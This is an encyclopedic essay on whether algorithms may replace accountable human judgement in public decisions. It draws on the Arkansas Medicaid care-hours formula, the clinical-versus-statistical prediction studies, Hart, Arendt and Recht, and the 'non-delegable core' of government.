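# Human responsibility for high-stakes decisions, and whether algorithms may replace political judgement

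## What the principle says

Human responsibility for high-stakes decisions is the principle that some decisions must be made by people who are accountable for them, however good a computed answer may be. Its defenders apply it mainly to governments and courts, and some extend it to lenders. The US state of Arkansas adopted the kind of arrangement the principle opposes. Until the end of 2015, nurses there assessed disabled people and decided how many hours of paid help at home each would receive under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. In January 2016 the state began using a formula to set the hours, and nurses could no longer add more when they thought someone had been given too few.

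The formula had defenders, who disagreed with its critics about whether a nurse's opinion was a safeguard or a defect. In May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the formula until it had properly adopted the rule, and state officials asked the federal Medicaid agency whether they could award hours some other way. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, George Failla, an official at the agency, replied that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Legal Aid of Arkansas, which had sued on behalf of seven recipients, objected that federal regulations did not require an algorithm, and that before 2016 the state had used an electronic assessment and still let nurses set the hours.

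### Terms

An algorithm is a fixed or learned procedure that turns recorded inputs into an output such as a score, a category or a payment. It need not involve AI. A clerk could have applied the Arkansas formula by hand, using a person's diagnosis and answers to a list of questions to sort them into a "resource utilization group", which determined their hours of care.

An automated decision takes effect without a person weighing the individual case. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in 2020, relied on automated vetting to identify eligible applicants. The High Court later found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

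Discretion is an official's legal power to choose among several lawful outcomes. An official can be the legal decision-maker without having any discretion. The Australian Department of Health's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) states that "assessment delegates" decide the level of care an older person may receive, and must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. Those rules may leave the delegate nothing to choose.

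Delegation means giving another person, body or system a decision to make. Governments could not work without it. A legislature delegates to a department, which delegates to a nurse. A person or body is accountable for a decision if they must explain it and someone else can sanction, remove or overrule them for it. A minister who delegates a decision usually remains accountable for it, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

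Political judgement is choosing between competing public values or interests when no agreed measure can settle the matter, and answering for the choice. In *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles*, the political scientist İbrahim Hatipoğlu gives the example of welfare fraud. The state wants to protect public money, but it also wants people in need to claim without fear, and it should not treat the poor as permanent suspects. Hatipoğlu writes, "No dataset can tell us how to rank these values." The term "wicked" comes from Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who used it for social problems that have no final formulation, no clear stopping point and no single test of success.

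Algorithms displace professional judgements as well as political ones. A nurse who concludes that a particular man needs help getting to bed is making a professional judgement, and other nurses could say whether it was sound. The limit on hours of care is a political judgement, because nursing expertise cannot settle how much a state should spend on home care, or at whose expense. According to Legal Aid, Arkansas had allowed up to 48 hours a week in its programme for the elderly and up to 56 in its programme for younger people, but after 2016 most recipients could get fewer than 40.

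### Four claims in one principle

Officials restated the principle several times in 2026. In February the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for "meaningful human oversight in every high-stakes decision - in justice, healthcare, credit", according to allAfrica's *Science-Led Governance of AI Can Help Power Sustainable Development*. Human oversight here means that a person reviews an algorithm's output before or after it takes effect. In October Namibia's Ministry of Justice and Labour Relations told the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, that AI in justice systems must stay transparent, accountable and under human control. The main point is in the headline of Whitehead (2026), *‘Responsibility Cannot Be Delegated to an Algorithm,’ Namibian Justice Official Tells OECD*.

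These and similar statements mix four separate claims. A person can accept any one of them and reject the rest, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The capacity claim is that algorithms cannot exercise judgement. South Africa's deputy justice minister, Andries Nel, made it at a legal conference in July, saying that AI can identify a precedent, "but it can't understand the moral weight of a decision" (SAnews, *Justice in the digital age must serve humanity, not replace it*, 2026). The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and several philosophers have argued along similar lines. Assessing the claim requires an account of what judging involves, and then tests of whether a system does it. Some versions cannot be tested this way because they define judgement as something only a being with a human life could have. Proponents of those versions must also show that what the algorithm lacks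 makes a difference to the decision or to the person who receives it.

The authority claim is that algorithms may not rule, even if they are capable of judgement. Test scores are not evidence for or against this claim. A stranger who always named the right sentence in a courtroom would still have no power to send anyone to prison. The relevant evidence is in constitutions, statutes and rulings, and in arguments about what makes the use of public power legitimate. Anyone who believes in a non-delegable core relies on some form of the authority claim, because they hold that some public decisions require a human decision-maker whatever the system can do.

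The responsibility claim is that responsibility disappears when an algorithm decides. Pope Leo XIV came close to this claim in his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching. He argued that moral responsibility cannot pass to automated systems, however sophisticated they become, according to Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical*. On war, he asked for a "chain of responsibility" so that blame would not fall on "the machine", according to Global Sisters Report.

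The word "cannot" in such statements can mean two things. If it means that transferring responsibility is impossible, then the minister who installs a system remains responsible for everything it does, and the statement gives no reason to keep the system out. If it means that officials must not attempt the transfer, it is a warning about how people behave. That warning can be tested against past failures by checking whether anyone had to explain the error, whether anyone could overrule it, and whether the person or body at fault faced consequences.

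The evidence from Arkansas is mixed. Griffen held the state's Department of Human Services in contempt of court, so a public body did answer for the formula. But the department said it needed a tool the federal agency would approve, while the federal official pointed to the tool in the state plan that the agency had approved. Both were organisations of people, and each referred the matter to the other. Responsibility can become harder to place along any chain of delegation, and an algorithm adds a link that cannot itself give an account. In Nel's own example, however, the software made responsibility no harder to place. Lawyers in the South African case of Mavundla had submitted written arguments that included fictitious case citations. Nel cited the case as a warning against relying too much on AI, and said that the duty to verify stays with the professional.

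The performance claim is that decisions are better when a person has the last word. This claim is empirical, and testing it requires comparing results with and without an override, which is a person's power to replace an algorithm's output with a different decision. It also requires agreement on what counts as a better result. A lender can check whether borrowers repaid. For care hours, one could count falls, hospital stays or successful appeals, though none of these quite measures whether a person had enough help. There is no agreed measure for the ceiling on hours, so the performance claim cannot be tested on the most clearly political choices.

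A study that found human overrides made decisions worse would weaken the performance claim but not the authority claim. A defender of the principle would then have to rely on the authority claim and argue that an answerable decision-maker is worth some loss of accuracy, and say roughly how much.

### Four degrees of automation

"Using an algorithm" covers arrangements that differ considerably in what they leave people to decide. The table describes four, using the example of a formula that calculates 30 hours of care a week.

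| Degree | What happens with the care hours | If no official acts |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm informs | The nurse sees a score for the person's needs and sets the hours | No hours begin |
| The algorithm recommends | The nurse sees the figure of 30 and accepts or changes it | No hours begin |
| The algorithm decides unless someone objects | The 30 hours begin on a set date, and an official may replace them | The 30 hours stand |
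| The algorithm decides finally | The 30 hours begin, and no official may change them for this person | The 30 hours stand |

Arkansas went from the top of the table to the bottom in one step. "Finally" applies only to the administration, because a court can still strike down the rule, as Griffen did, or order a new decision.

An algorithm's recommendation has no effect until someone, such as a nurse, approves it, whereas a decision that stands unless someone objects takes effect if the nurse does nothing. In practice, this difference can gradually disappear. An official who has too many files, or who must justify in writing every departure from the computed figure but not accepting it, may sign whatever appears on the screen. The decision would then be legally recorded as a human one, although nobody had weighed the case.

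Hatipoğlu doubts that the familiar remedy of a "human in the loop", a person placed somewhere in the process, is enough. If the algorithm already structures the options, defines the categories and shifts the burden of proof, the review may come too late. For example, someone a model has flagged as a likely fraud reaches the reviewing official as a suspect who must produce documents. The objection has force even against an algorithm that only informs, because what officials see first can shape what they think to ask. Review may still be useful when the reviewer has time, the underlying file and the power to set the categories aside, rather than only the score.

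### Choosing a policy and applying it

In a common compromise, people choose the policy and algorithms apply it. For example, elected officials decide how much to spend on home care and who should come first, and a formula applies the same rules to every applicant. This has considerable merit because it leaves the ranking of values to people whom voters can remove, and it keeps an applicant's result from depending on which nurse assesses them.

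However, case-by-case discretion always involves a little policy-making, because somebody has to interpret a policy before anyone can apply it. Arkansas allowed extra hours to people who met special criteria, such as relying on machines that help with breathing. That wording doesn't settle whether someone who uses such a machine only at night relies on it. A nurse who decides that they do has applied the policy but also slightly extended it, and if most nurses decide the same way, their interpretation becomes the policy.

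An algorithm needs the same interpretation, but earlier. Someone must turn "relies on" into a box that an assessor can tick, and must pick a threshold, the score or value at which the output changes what happens to a person. Hatipoğlu argues that such settings contain political choices in technical form, so citizens get a score or a flag where they once got a decision they could dispute. The person who writes the definition may be a contractor or programmer who never thought of the work as policy.

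Interpreting once, in advance, for everybody also lets the public read the result and argue about it before it takes effect, which they cannot do when officials use their discretion case by case. This was the basis of the Arkansas ruling. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the court found that the public notice had not described the specific nature and significance of the change in method. The judge did not forbid the state to use a formula, but required it to adopt the formula openly, as it would any other rule.

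### Decisions that put money at risk

A financing decision is risk-bearing when someone commits money before anyone knows the outcome, and someone else may bear the loss. A bank, for example, lends its depositors' money. A government pays the premium on disaster insurance before the storm season, and if the policy does not pay out, households go without. When a state cannot repay a loan, the loss may fall on the lenders' own taxpayers, or on citizens of the borrowing state who had no part in the loan. Care hours and social grants, by contrast, are transfers, which the state does not expect to get back.

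A lending decision can depend on a political choice as well as on an algorithm's estimate of risk. Suppose a loan of 100 earns a bank 5 if the borrower repays and costs it 60 if the borrower defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, the bank expects to gain 5(1 − *p*) − 60*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 5/65, or 1 in 13. If the state guarantees half of any loss, the bank's own loss falls to 30 and the cut-off rises to 5/35, or 1 in 7. An applicant with a one-in-ten chance of default would then be accepted, but would be refused without the guarantee, with the same score. The algorithm only estimates *p*. Whether taxpayers should carry half the loss so that more people can borrow is a political judgement, and a more accurate estimate would not settle it.

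Finance is also a fairer test of the performance claim than welfare, because lenders record whether borrowers repay. But a bank seldom learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a wrong refusal harms someone who does not appear in the bank's accounts.

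## Whether judgement can be computed

The capacity claim, that algorithms cannot exercise judgement, relies on accounts of judging that are mostly older than computers. These accounts agree that judging is difficult because a person must deal with a particular case that no rule settles. The evidence against the claim comes from sociologists, psychologists and economists, who have compared people's predictions with those of simple formulas since the 1920s. The formulas have usually done as well or better.

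### Judging without a rule

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle called the ability to judge well in practical matters *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. He defined it by first ruling out science and craft. Science demonstrates things that could not be otherwise, and nobody deliberates about those. Craft aims at a separate product, such as a house, whereas good action is its own end. He concluded that practical wisdom is a reasoned capacity to act with regard to what is good or bad for human beings. He thought political wisdom was the same state of mind applied to a city.

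Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that chicken is wholesome is more likely to make people healthy than someone who knows that light meat is wholesome but not which meats are light. Knowledge of particulars comes from experience, which takes time, and this is why Aristotle saw young mathematicians but no young people with practical wisdom. Practical wisdom also requires good character. Aristotle used "cleverness" for the ability to reach any goal, good or bad, whereas practical wisdom finds the means to the right goal, which virtue supplies.

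The point about experience is weaker against algorithms than it looks, because a statistical model also learns from past cases. The point about character is harder to answer, because a system that maximises whatever objective its designers give it has cleverness in Aristotle's sense, and would pursue a bad objective as competently as a good one.

*Of Equity*, a chapter of the same work, applies the idea to law. Laws are general, and some cases do not fit them. In such cases, the equitable judge corrects the law as the lawgiver would have done if present. Aristotle compared this to the leaden rule that masons used on Lesbos, a measuring strip that bent to the shape of the stone.

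The political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote in *Postscriptum to Thinking* that thinking tends to generalise, while judging always deals with particulars. In a text reprinted in *Responsabilidade e julgamento* (2004), she observed that in everyday life people apply general rules to cases without ever questioning the rules. She wanted to know what they could rely on when they had to tell right from wrong for themselves. This was a practical question for Arendt, a refugee from Nazi Germany, where many respectable people had easily exchanged one set of rules for another.

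In *Between Past and Future*, Arendt drew her answer from Kant. A person judging a political matter imagines how it looks from the positions of people who are absent. Arendt distinguished this from empathy, and from counting opinions and joining the majority. The judge still thinks for themselves but sets their private interests aside. The more standpoints they consider, the more valid their conclusion. An official setting a ceiling on care hours would have to consider it from the positions of the disabled man, the daughter who provides the remaining care unpaid, and the taxpayer. On this account, an opinion can be better or worse even though nobody can prove it. Its quality depends on how the official reached it, so a follow-up study of outcomes could not settle whether it was good.

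### When the aim is unclear

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard legal account of this problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers a car, but may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges "open texture" and gave two causes. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their aim is incomplete. The people who banned vehicles wanted quiet, but had never considered whether to give up some quiet for the pleasure of children in toy cars. Whoever decides the case has to choose between those interests, and that choice makes the aim more definite.

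Better forecasting would help with unforeseen facts, but neither forecasting nor a search of the legislators' papers could fill in the incomplete aim, because the legislators had never formed the relevant preference. Hart still thought rules were useful. He argued against the sceptics of his day that most cases fall within a rule's settled core and need no fresh judgement.

In planning, the aim may be unclear from the start. Rittel and Webber set out the idea of wicked problems in full in a 1973 paper, arguing that describing such a problem already commits a planner to a kind of solution. A planner who defines poverty as a lack of income will propose money, while one who defines it as a lack of skills will propose training. They added that each wicked problem is essentially unique and that every attempt to solve it has lasting effects. A city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and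 then undo the effects. Both features make machine learning hard to apply, because it needs many similar cases and mistakes that do little harm.

The political scientists Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger argue that algorithms used in government have no "ground truth" for political decisions, meaning known right answers from which to learn. Any claim that a machine would make better political decisions depends on a standard for a good decision, but citizens of a democracy hold competing standards, and none of them is entitled to declare their own correct. Even when nearly everyone wants the same result, such as less crime, it is hard to tell whether a given policy produced it, and people may later change their minds about what they wanted. Democracies deal with this by judging decisions partly on procedure, including whether citizens could take part, object and reverse the result.

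König and Wenzelburger accepted algorithms for choosing the means to a goal that voters or their representatives have already set, if the goal is stable and unambiguous and similar situations recur often. They objected to letting algorithms set the goal. But without an agreed standard, nobody can show that a machine's ranking of public values is better or worse than a minister's. The case for the minister then depends on the procedure that put them in office rather than on the quality of their ranking.

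Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he distinguished deciding, which is calculation and can be programmed, from choosing, which is the product of judgement and draws on emotion and lived experience. He was replying in part to John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought that judges know things because they have bodies, grew up in families and have to live with other people, so a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. He also made a separate claim, a version of the authority claim, that there are tasks we ought not to give computers even if they can do them.

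### The evidence for formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl put the opposing case in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). By "clinical" he meant any informal judgement a specialist makes in their head, and by "statistical" a fixed formula based on how often things happened in the past. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl only considered questions with a short list of possible outcomes, and required the specialist and the formula to work from the same information. Meehl concluded that under those conditions the formula would never do worse than the specialist.

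His earliest example was a 1928 study of parole in Illinois by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, and added up the scores. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess also compared the scores with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men.

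| Predictor | Right about men expected to keep parole | Right about men expected to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The score did at least as well as each psychiatrist in both columns, though it tied in one case and led by only one point in another. It also classified every man, while the psychiatrists could mark a case as uncertain. But about half of the men it classified as likely violators did not violate parole.

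Later reviews found the same pattern across many fields. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons of formulas with specialists. Formulas were clearly more accurate, by about five percentage points or more, in 46 percent of them, the two were roughly equal in 48 percent, and specialists were clearly better in fewer than 6 percent. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 comparisons and found that statistical methods did better in 52 percent, the two were about equal in 38 percent, and specialists did better in 10 percent.

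The formulas could be simple. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, called a model "improper" if its weights were not the best possible, for example because it counted every factor equally, as Burgess had. Even these models beat clinical intuition at predicting a numerical result, such as a graduate student's grades, from numerical information. Dawes thought people were good at knowing which factors mattered but bad at combining them.

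In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the economists and computer scientists Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jure Leskovec, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan used machine learning to study bail decisions for more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges deciding on bail to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so the law determined which outcome the algorithm should predict. Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released missed a court date.

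Comparing the algorithm with the judges was difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random, and on some judges being more lenient than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until the total jailed matched a stricter judge's, and compared the results. In their simulations, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing missed dates. They also found versions that cut missed dates while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. These simulations used past records, and no court had tried the algorithm.

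### Inconsistent judges

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made a different complaint about human judgement in *Noise* (2021). The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi quote Sunstein's definition of noise, "unwanted variability in judgments", in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. The book *Noise* cites a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges set sentences for the same 16 imaginary cases. They all agreed on prison in only three. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average. At an insurance company, two underwriters pricing the same risk typically differed by 55 percent, while executives had expected about 10 percent.

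If a true value exists, average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, so reducing either improves accuracy. But noise can be measured without knowing the true value, just as one can see that shots are scattered from the back of a target, where the bullseye is not visible. The noise argument therefore applies to more decisions than Meehl's does. For example, nobody can say what the right sentence for a given fraud is, but it is hard to defend a system in which the sentence depends on which judge was free.

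However, the argument holds only if the variability is unwanted. Kahneman and his co-authors treated judgement as a kind of measurement, with the human mind as the instrument, so two people judging the same case should agree. Political judgement in Arendt's sense is not measurement. Parliaments exist because people disagree about matters such as the welfare budget, so members are expected to vote differently. Sentencing falls somewhere in between, because the law requires judges to treat offenders equally and also to consider each one as an individual.

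### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that Meehl's result is true almost by definition. Suppose a group of prisoners has identical records, and a share *q* of them will violate parole. A forecaster gives each man a probability *p* and pays a penalty of (*p* − 1)² if he violates and *p*² if he does not. This is the Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts. The average penalty is

*q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

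The first term on the right is the same for every forecaster, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The best forecast for each man is therefore the group's rate. If 30 of 100 such men will violate, forecasting 30 percent for all of them gives an average squared error of 0.21. A psychiatrist who forecasts 10 percent for half of them and 50 percent for the rest, but can't tell which men are more likely to violate, has an average squared error of 0.25.

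A specialist can do better than a statistical table only by knowing something that is not in the record. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Meehl accepted that a clinician would notice the leg and a table would not. But he argued that we can count how often clinicians are right when they call a case an exception, and should ignore them if they still do worse than the table. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because once everyone agrees to score decisions by an average, the scoring rule determines that the best method is statistical.

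This explains why no one can beat the ideal table without extra information, but not why experienced psychiatrists did no better than a sum of ones and zeros, which is far from an ideal table. Nor does it explain why the psychologist Jack Sawyer's 1966 review found no advantage for clinicians in studies where they had interviews that the formula lacked. Recht's criticism applies better to the conclusions people draw from the comparisons than to the comparisons themselves. He also warns that tables go out of date as populations change, and that specialists who constantly defer to them lose their skill.

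Recht's book *The Irrational Decision* (2026) extends the argument from prediction to what he calls mathematical rationality. Bultheel's review of the same title (2026) lists its four tools: optimisation, game theory, randomised experiments and statistical prediction. According to Kun's *Irrational Decision Book Review* (2026), Recht would use them only when the measure of success is unambiguous, measurable and stable, when the people concerned agree that a mathematical answer is good enough, and when someone can state the problem as one of optimisation. He thinks moral values and expertise should guide other decisions.

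Kun largely agrees but objects that the book is hardly about computers. Its examples of failure, such as school closures during the pandemic and some cancer screening, could have happened with pencil and paper. This objection widens Recht's point, because if the trouble is a missing measure of success, it applies equally to an official adding up points on a form.

Political disagreement fails Recht's first condition. In Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, a friend of Recht's, gives the example of a town that can afford either a playground or a fire station. Recht writes there that "we can't optimize a trade-off". That is slightly too strong, because calculation can find the options where improving on one aim means giving up some of another, and discard the rest. For example, the two bail results show that New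 York could have fewer missed court dates, fewer people in jail, or some of each, but the city still has to choose.

A contributor to the blog post *Against shallow anti-rational humanism* asks what critics of decision theory would use instead, and defends writing goals down formally because it shows people what they are trading off. This is a fair reply to anyone who would leave the goals vague, but it doesn't address Recht's claim that writing goals down does not settle which should take priority.

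### How many decisions have an outcome to score

The prediction studies and the philosophers mostly addressed different kinds of decisions. Meehl's comparisons required an outcome that both sides accepted, while Arendt, Hart, and König and Wenzelburger wrote about decisions that lack one. Public decisions include both kinds, often in the same case file.

| Decision | Outcome that could score it | Choice the score leaves open |
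|---|---|---|
| Paying a tax credit | None needed, since the rule fixes the amount | Who should qualify |
| Bail | Whether the defendant returns to court | How many people to jail to prevent missed dates |
| Parole | Whether the prisoner offends again | How much risk to accept for a person's freedom |
| Length of a sentence | Reoffending, in part | What punishment is for |
| Playground or fire station | None agreed | Whose need comes first |

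Most public decisions probably resemble the tax credit. Benefit offices and tax authorities decide huge numbers of cases under rules whose meaning is rarely in doubt, as Hart would have expected. Decisions that depend on prediction, such as bail and parole, are fewer but still frequent enough for a formula to be fitted to past cases. When New Zealand's government reviewed its algorithms in 2018, it listed more than 30, including some for forecasting demand for services, estimating the risk of reoffending and finding tax fraud. Decisions without any agreed outcome are rare by comparison, because a parliament sets a budget once a year and a town seldom builds a fire station.

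Counting decisions this way understates the importance of the rare ones, though, because each sets the terms for thousands of routine ones. The ceiling on care hours in Arkansas was one choice, and it affected everyone in the programme. The evidence for formulas therefore covers a large share of individual decisions but a small share of the choices that shape them, including where to set the threshold.

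Many decisions are mixed, and in these the outcome that is easy to count can crowd out the others. Solove and Matsumi quote the legal scholar Laurence Tribe's warning that "readily quantifiable variables" could dwarf those that are harder to measure. A parole board that scores itself only on reoffending will gradually stop asking whether a prisoner has served enough time, which would change policy without a vote.

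### Systems that interpret text

In 2024 Solove and Matsumi wrote that machine decision-making "currently cannot incorporate emotion, morality, or value judgments". This is no longer true of what machines produce. Language models in late 2026 can read a case file in ordinary prose, pick out the unusual facts and argue both sides of whether a mobility scooter is a vehicle. They can recommend an answer and give reasons that refer to the rule's purpose and the people it affects. They have also proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, although on Aristotle's view skill in mathematics is poor evidence of practical wisdom.

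Language models undermine several of the older arguments. A model that reads that Professor Glotz has broken his leg will revise its forecast for Friday. Open texture no longer stops a machine from interpreting rules, since a model can reason about the toy car as a competent lawyer does. Recht's book argues that we cannot mechanise a problem if we cannot state the actions, outcomes and measures precisely. But people now ask language models open questions without specifying a measure, and get usable answers. Recht's claim is defensible in a weaker form, that nobody can show such an answer to be the best one.

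One might reply that the models only imitate understanding. The bioethicist DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, tries to show that this affects the decisions themselves. He holds that high-stakes decisions combine facts with what people owe one another. In his example, a motorway pile-up sends more injured people to a hospital than its staff can treat. The doctors go back and forth between medical facts and moral claims, revising their judgements as the situation changes. DeVita argues that they can do this because years of living among other people have given them empathy and a sense of how their conduct affects others. A machine has no such life, so it cannot acquire this moral knowledge or make decisions that depend on it.

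DeVita considers the objection that a machine does not need lived experience if it has enough data on how people judge. The philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg proposed something like this for allocating donated kidneys. Surveys would identify the features people consider relevant, such as age, health and time on the waiting list. Designers would remove the influence of race and other sources of bias, and the system would combine the results with ethical rules.

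DeVita replies that people rightly depart from rules and past behaviour when a situation calls for it, and that this flexibility is hard to program. That reply is now largely out of date, because language models already adapt their answers to context. His better replies are that the people whose judgements make up a dataset may be mistaken about what is right, that someone has to decide whose judgements to include, and that a complete list of relevant features would still not determine whether health should count for more than waiting time.

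But these replies apply to doctors as well. They too learned their morals from whoever happened to be around them, and they disagree about age and waiting time. DeVita establishes that allocating kidneys involves a choice of values, whoever makes it, but not that a social life makes the choice better. He also cites a poisoning and two lawsuits over deaths in which the victims or those close to them had used ChatGPT. These cases are reasons for caution about particular products, but they cannot show what every future system must lack.

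The arguments that hold up concern aims. A model that reasons perfectly about the toy car still has to rank quiet against play, and the rule does not rank them. According to the publisher's description on Barnes & Noble, Recht's *The Irrational Decision* (2026) reveals why "only humans can resolve" questions of value. The lack of an agreed measure shows only that calculation cannot find the correct ranking, and leaves open who may choose one. Aristotle's point about character also holds up, as a question about whose goals a clever system serves and how anyone would check.

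Arendt's account also survives, in a different form. A model can describe the standpoints of absent people, perhaps more of them than a tired official would think of. But if every office in a country consults the same model, citizens get the same opinion everywhere instead of the opinions of many people who could notice each other's mistakes. This uniformity is mostly an advantage when predicting missed court dates, but using the same model to decide what the disabled man, his daughter and the taxpayer owe one another would settle a political disagreement throughout the country without anyone having argued it out.

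## Whether authority can be handed to a system that cannot answer for it

Calculation cannot rank public values, but that does not settle who may rank them. According to the authority claim, some of these choices belong to people even if a machine would make them equally well. In *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025), Zeynep Engin and David Hand use "non-delegable core" for the functions of government that must stay under human authority because democratic legitimacy requires it, whether or not a machine is technically able to perform them.

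### Which decisions belong to the core

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, turned the idea into a test. A public decision belongs to the core if it meets any one of four criteria: it determines someone's fundamental rights, exercises coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or calls for moral judgement about a situation that nobody could fully specify beforehand. Their examples are a welfare determination, a bail decision and a child protection referral. They rely on existing constitutional and human rights traditions to define which rights are fundamental, and leave the exact boundary in each field to later work.

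Drawing that boundary will be hard, because each criterion has awkward cases as well as clear ones.

| Criterion | Clear case | Awkward case |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | Taking a child away from its parents | Adding every citizen to the electoral roll at 18 |
| Coercive power | Holding a defendant in jail before trial | Sending a fixed fine to a driver caught by a speed camera |
| Irreversible consequences | Deporting someone to a country where they may be killed | Closing a flood barrier that saves a city and ruins farmland |
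| Contextual moral judgement | Deciding whether a neglectful parent should get another chance | Waiving a late fee for an applicant whose husband has just died |

Few people would insist that an official decide every case listed on the right. The electoral roll and the speed camera follow rules that require no judgement, the flood barrier may have to close before anyone can meet to decide, and the late fee is minor. The test should probably include how much is at stake and how much the rule leaves to judgement, as well as the kind of decision.

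For decisions inside the core, a person must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding", so that the decision consists of that person's judgement. Supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not enough. If care hours belong to the core, a nurse could look at a formula's score and perhaps its recommendation, but the state could not let 30 hours of care begin automatically and wait for someone to object.

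Engin and colleagues base this requirement on a chain of authorisation. Voters elect a parliament, which empowers a minister, who empowers an official, and each can hold the next to account. An algorithm is answerable in a limited sense, because engineers can log its outputs and auditors can inspect its logic. But it cannot bear responsibility, so a chain that ends with an algorithm has nobody at its end to hold responsible. Engin and colleagues leave open whether people are better judges than machines, and their argument does not depend on it. Weizenbaum, by contrast, thought computers lacked the wisdom for certain decisions.

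The image of a chain combines permission, which passes down from voters to the decision, with explanation, which passes back up. Permission can exist without explanation. If a parliament votes to let a formula set speeding fines, the formula has permission, but nobody can question or dismiss it. Engin and colleagues also say that authorisation is structurally a relationship between humans, and cite Hart. However, Hart explained legal powers by rules that officials accept, and such rules already give powers to ministries and companies. Those bodies act through people, so the example doesn't refute the claim, but it does suggest that the argument relies more on accountability than on authorisation.

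### Why better systems are harder to overrule

Both papers describe an "accountability-capability paradox", in which the better a system performs, the less anyone can meaningfully second-guess it. To see why, suppose an official and an algorithm each answer a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, and make their mistakes independently. If both are right 90 percent of the time, each is right in half of their disagreements. If the algorithm improves to 98 percent while the official stays at 90, the chance that the algorithm is right and the official wrong is 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098, and the chance of the reverse is 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018. The algorithm is then right in 0.098/0.116, or about 84 percent, of disagreements. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it is right in about 99 percent of them.

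An official who wants to get cases right should therefore defer to the algorithm, unless they have relevant information that it lacks. Engin and colleagues think this deference amounts to delegation. They argue that further technical progress cannot relieve the pressure to defer, and that only institutions designed to keep people in charge can resist it.

Such institutions might make more mistakes than the algorithm would alone. On the same numbers, over 100,000 cases, an official working alone makes 10,000 mistakes and the 98 percent algorithm makes 2,000. An official who always follows the algorithm also makes 2,000, but is only a formality. One who really decides will probably make between 2,000 and 10,000. Engin and colleagues accept that refusing to use a capable system can itself fail the public. Yet they apply the core "regardless of technical capability", so they set no number of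 mistakes above which a person should no longer decide.

This calculation works only for questions with a right answer. A minister deciding whether quiet in the park matters more than play may still feel pressure to defer to a machine. That pressure comes from the machine's reputation in other fields, not its record on this kind of question, so the minister has better grounds for resisting it.

### Three objections to the core

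Some critics say that an algorithm's decisions are already human ones, because people write the rules it follows. Engin and colleagues reply that decisions in the core are those for which nobody could write adequate rules in advance. When an algorithm applies a principle to circumstances its designers never imagined, the designers have not decided that case. This reply works well for Hart's toy car, because the people who banned vehicles had never formed a view on it. However, it supports only the criterion of contextual moral judgement. A speeding fine is coercive, but a legislature can specify it completely, so the people who set the amount did decide what each speeding driver would pay.

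Another suggestion is to have a second AI system check the first. Engin and colleagues answer that this lengthens the chain of responsibility without ending it in a person. They are right that the second system cannot bear responsibility either, but their reply only rules out arrangements where no person is responsible at the end. If a head of department answered for both systems, the chain would end in a person, even if that person never reviewed an individual case.

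Engin and colleagues think the strongest objection is that a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but reply that these gains improve what a system does without providing anyone who answers for it. If a formula wrongly cuts a woman's hours of care, a complete log lets her prove the mistake, but she also needs an official with the power to restore her hours, and someone who will sanction that official for ignoring her. An official responsible for the formula could restore the hours, and the minister could impose the sanction. So the replies to these objections establish that somebody must answer for each decision, but not that this person must take part in making it.

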